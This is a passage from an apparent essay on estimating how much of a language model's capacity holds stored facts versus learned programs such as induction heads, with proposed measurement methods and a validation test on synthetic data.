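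The programs may also be a sizable part of the total. A million programs as long as the one for an induction head would take 1.4 billion bits, which is comparable to the store in the example above. The boundary between programs and facts is unclear. Although the entry for "6 and 9" is a stored item, a short rule generates the whole table it belongs to. A unit for results between 150 and 180 is a rule, but if a model needs thousands of such rules, listing them may take as much space as a table.

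### How to measure the shares

Morris and colleagues separate what a model has memorised about particular training texts from what it has learned in general. They compare how well the model compresses a text with how well a reference model, often larger and trained on more data, compresses it. Only information that the reference model lacks counts as memorised. Both models have probably seen many times that Paris is the capital of France, so that fact counts as general learning. The method therefore does not measure the size of the model's store of facts.

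A better way to estimate the size of the store would be to draw facts at random from a large database and compare the model's predictions with those of a baseline that knows only the general patterns. If the baseline gives the right birth year a probability of 1/128 and the model gives it 1/2, the model has supplied 6 bits. Adding up these bits, and subtracting for confident mistakes, gives a lower limit on the size of the store. If the baseline misses some rules that the model has learned, the total will include those rules as well as facts.

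One would need to extract the programs from the model, count their bits in a fixed language, and run them in place of the parts they describe. The total should also include the bits needed to encode whatever the programs and the stored facts together fail to predict. Nobody has extracted programs from a whole language model in this way. So far, decompilation has covered only small transformers trained on single tasks.

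The results should include how much each part contributes to the predictions as well as its share of the bits. An induction head's program would be less than a millionth as long as a 2-billion-bit store, but deleting the program could make predictions worse across a wide range of text.

Before anyone trusts such an estimate for a commercial model, they should test it on models whose training text was generated from a known set of rules and a known number of random facts. If the experimenter adds facts but keeps the rules the same, a sound method should find a larger store of facts and programs of the same length.
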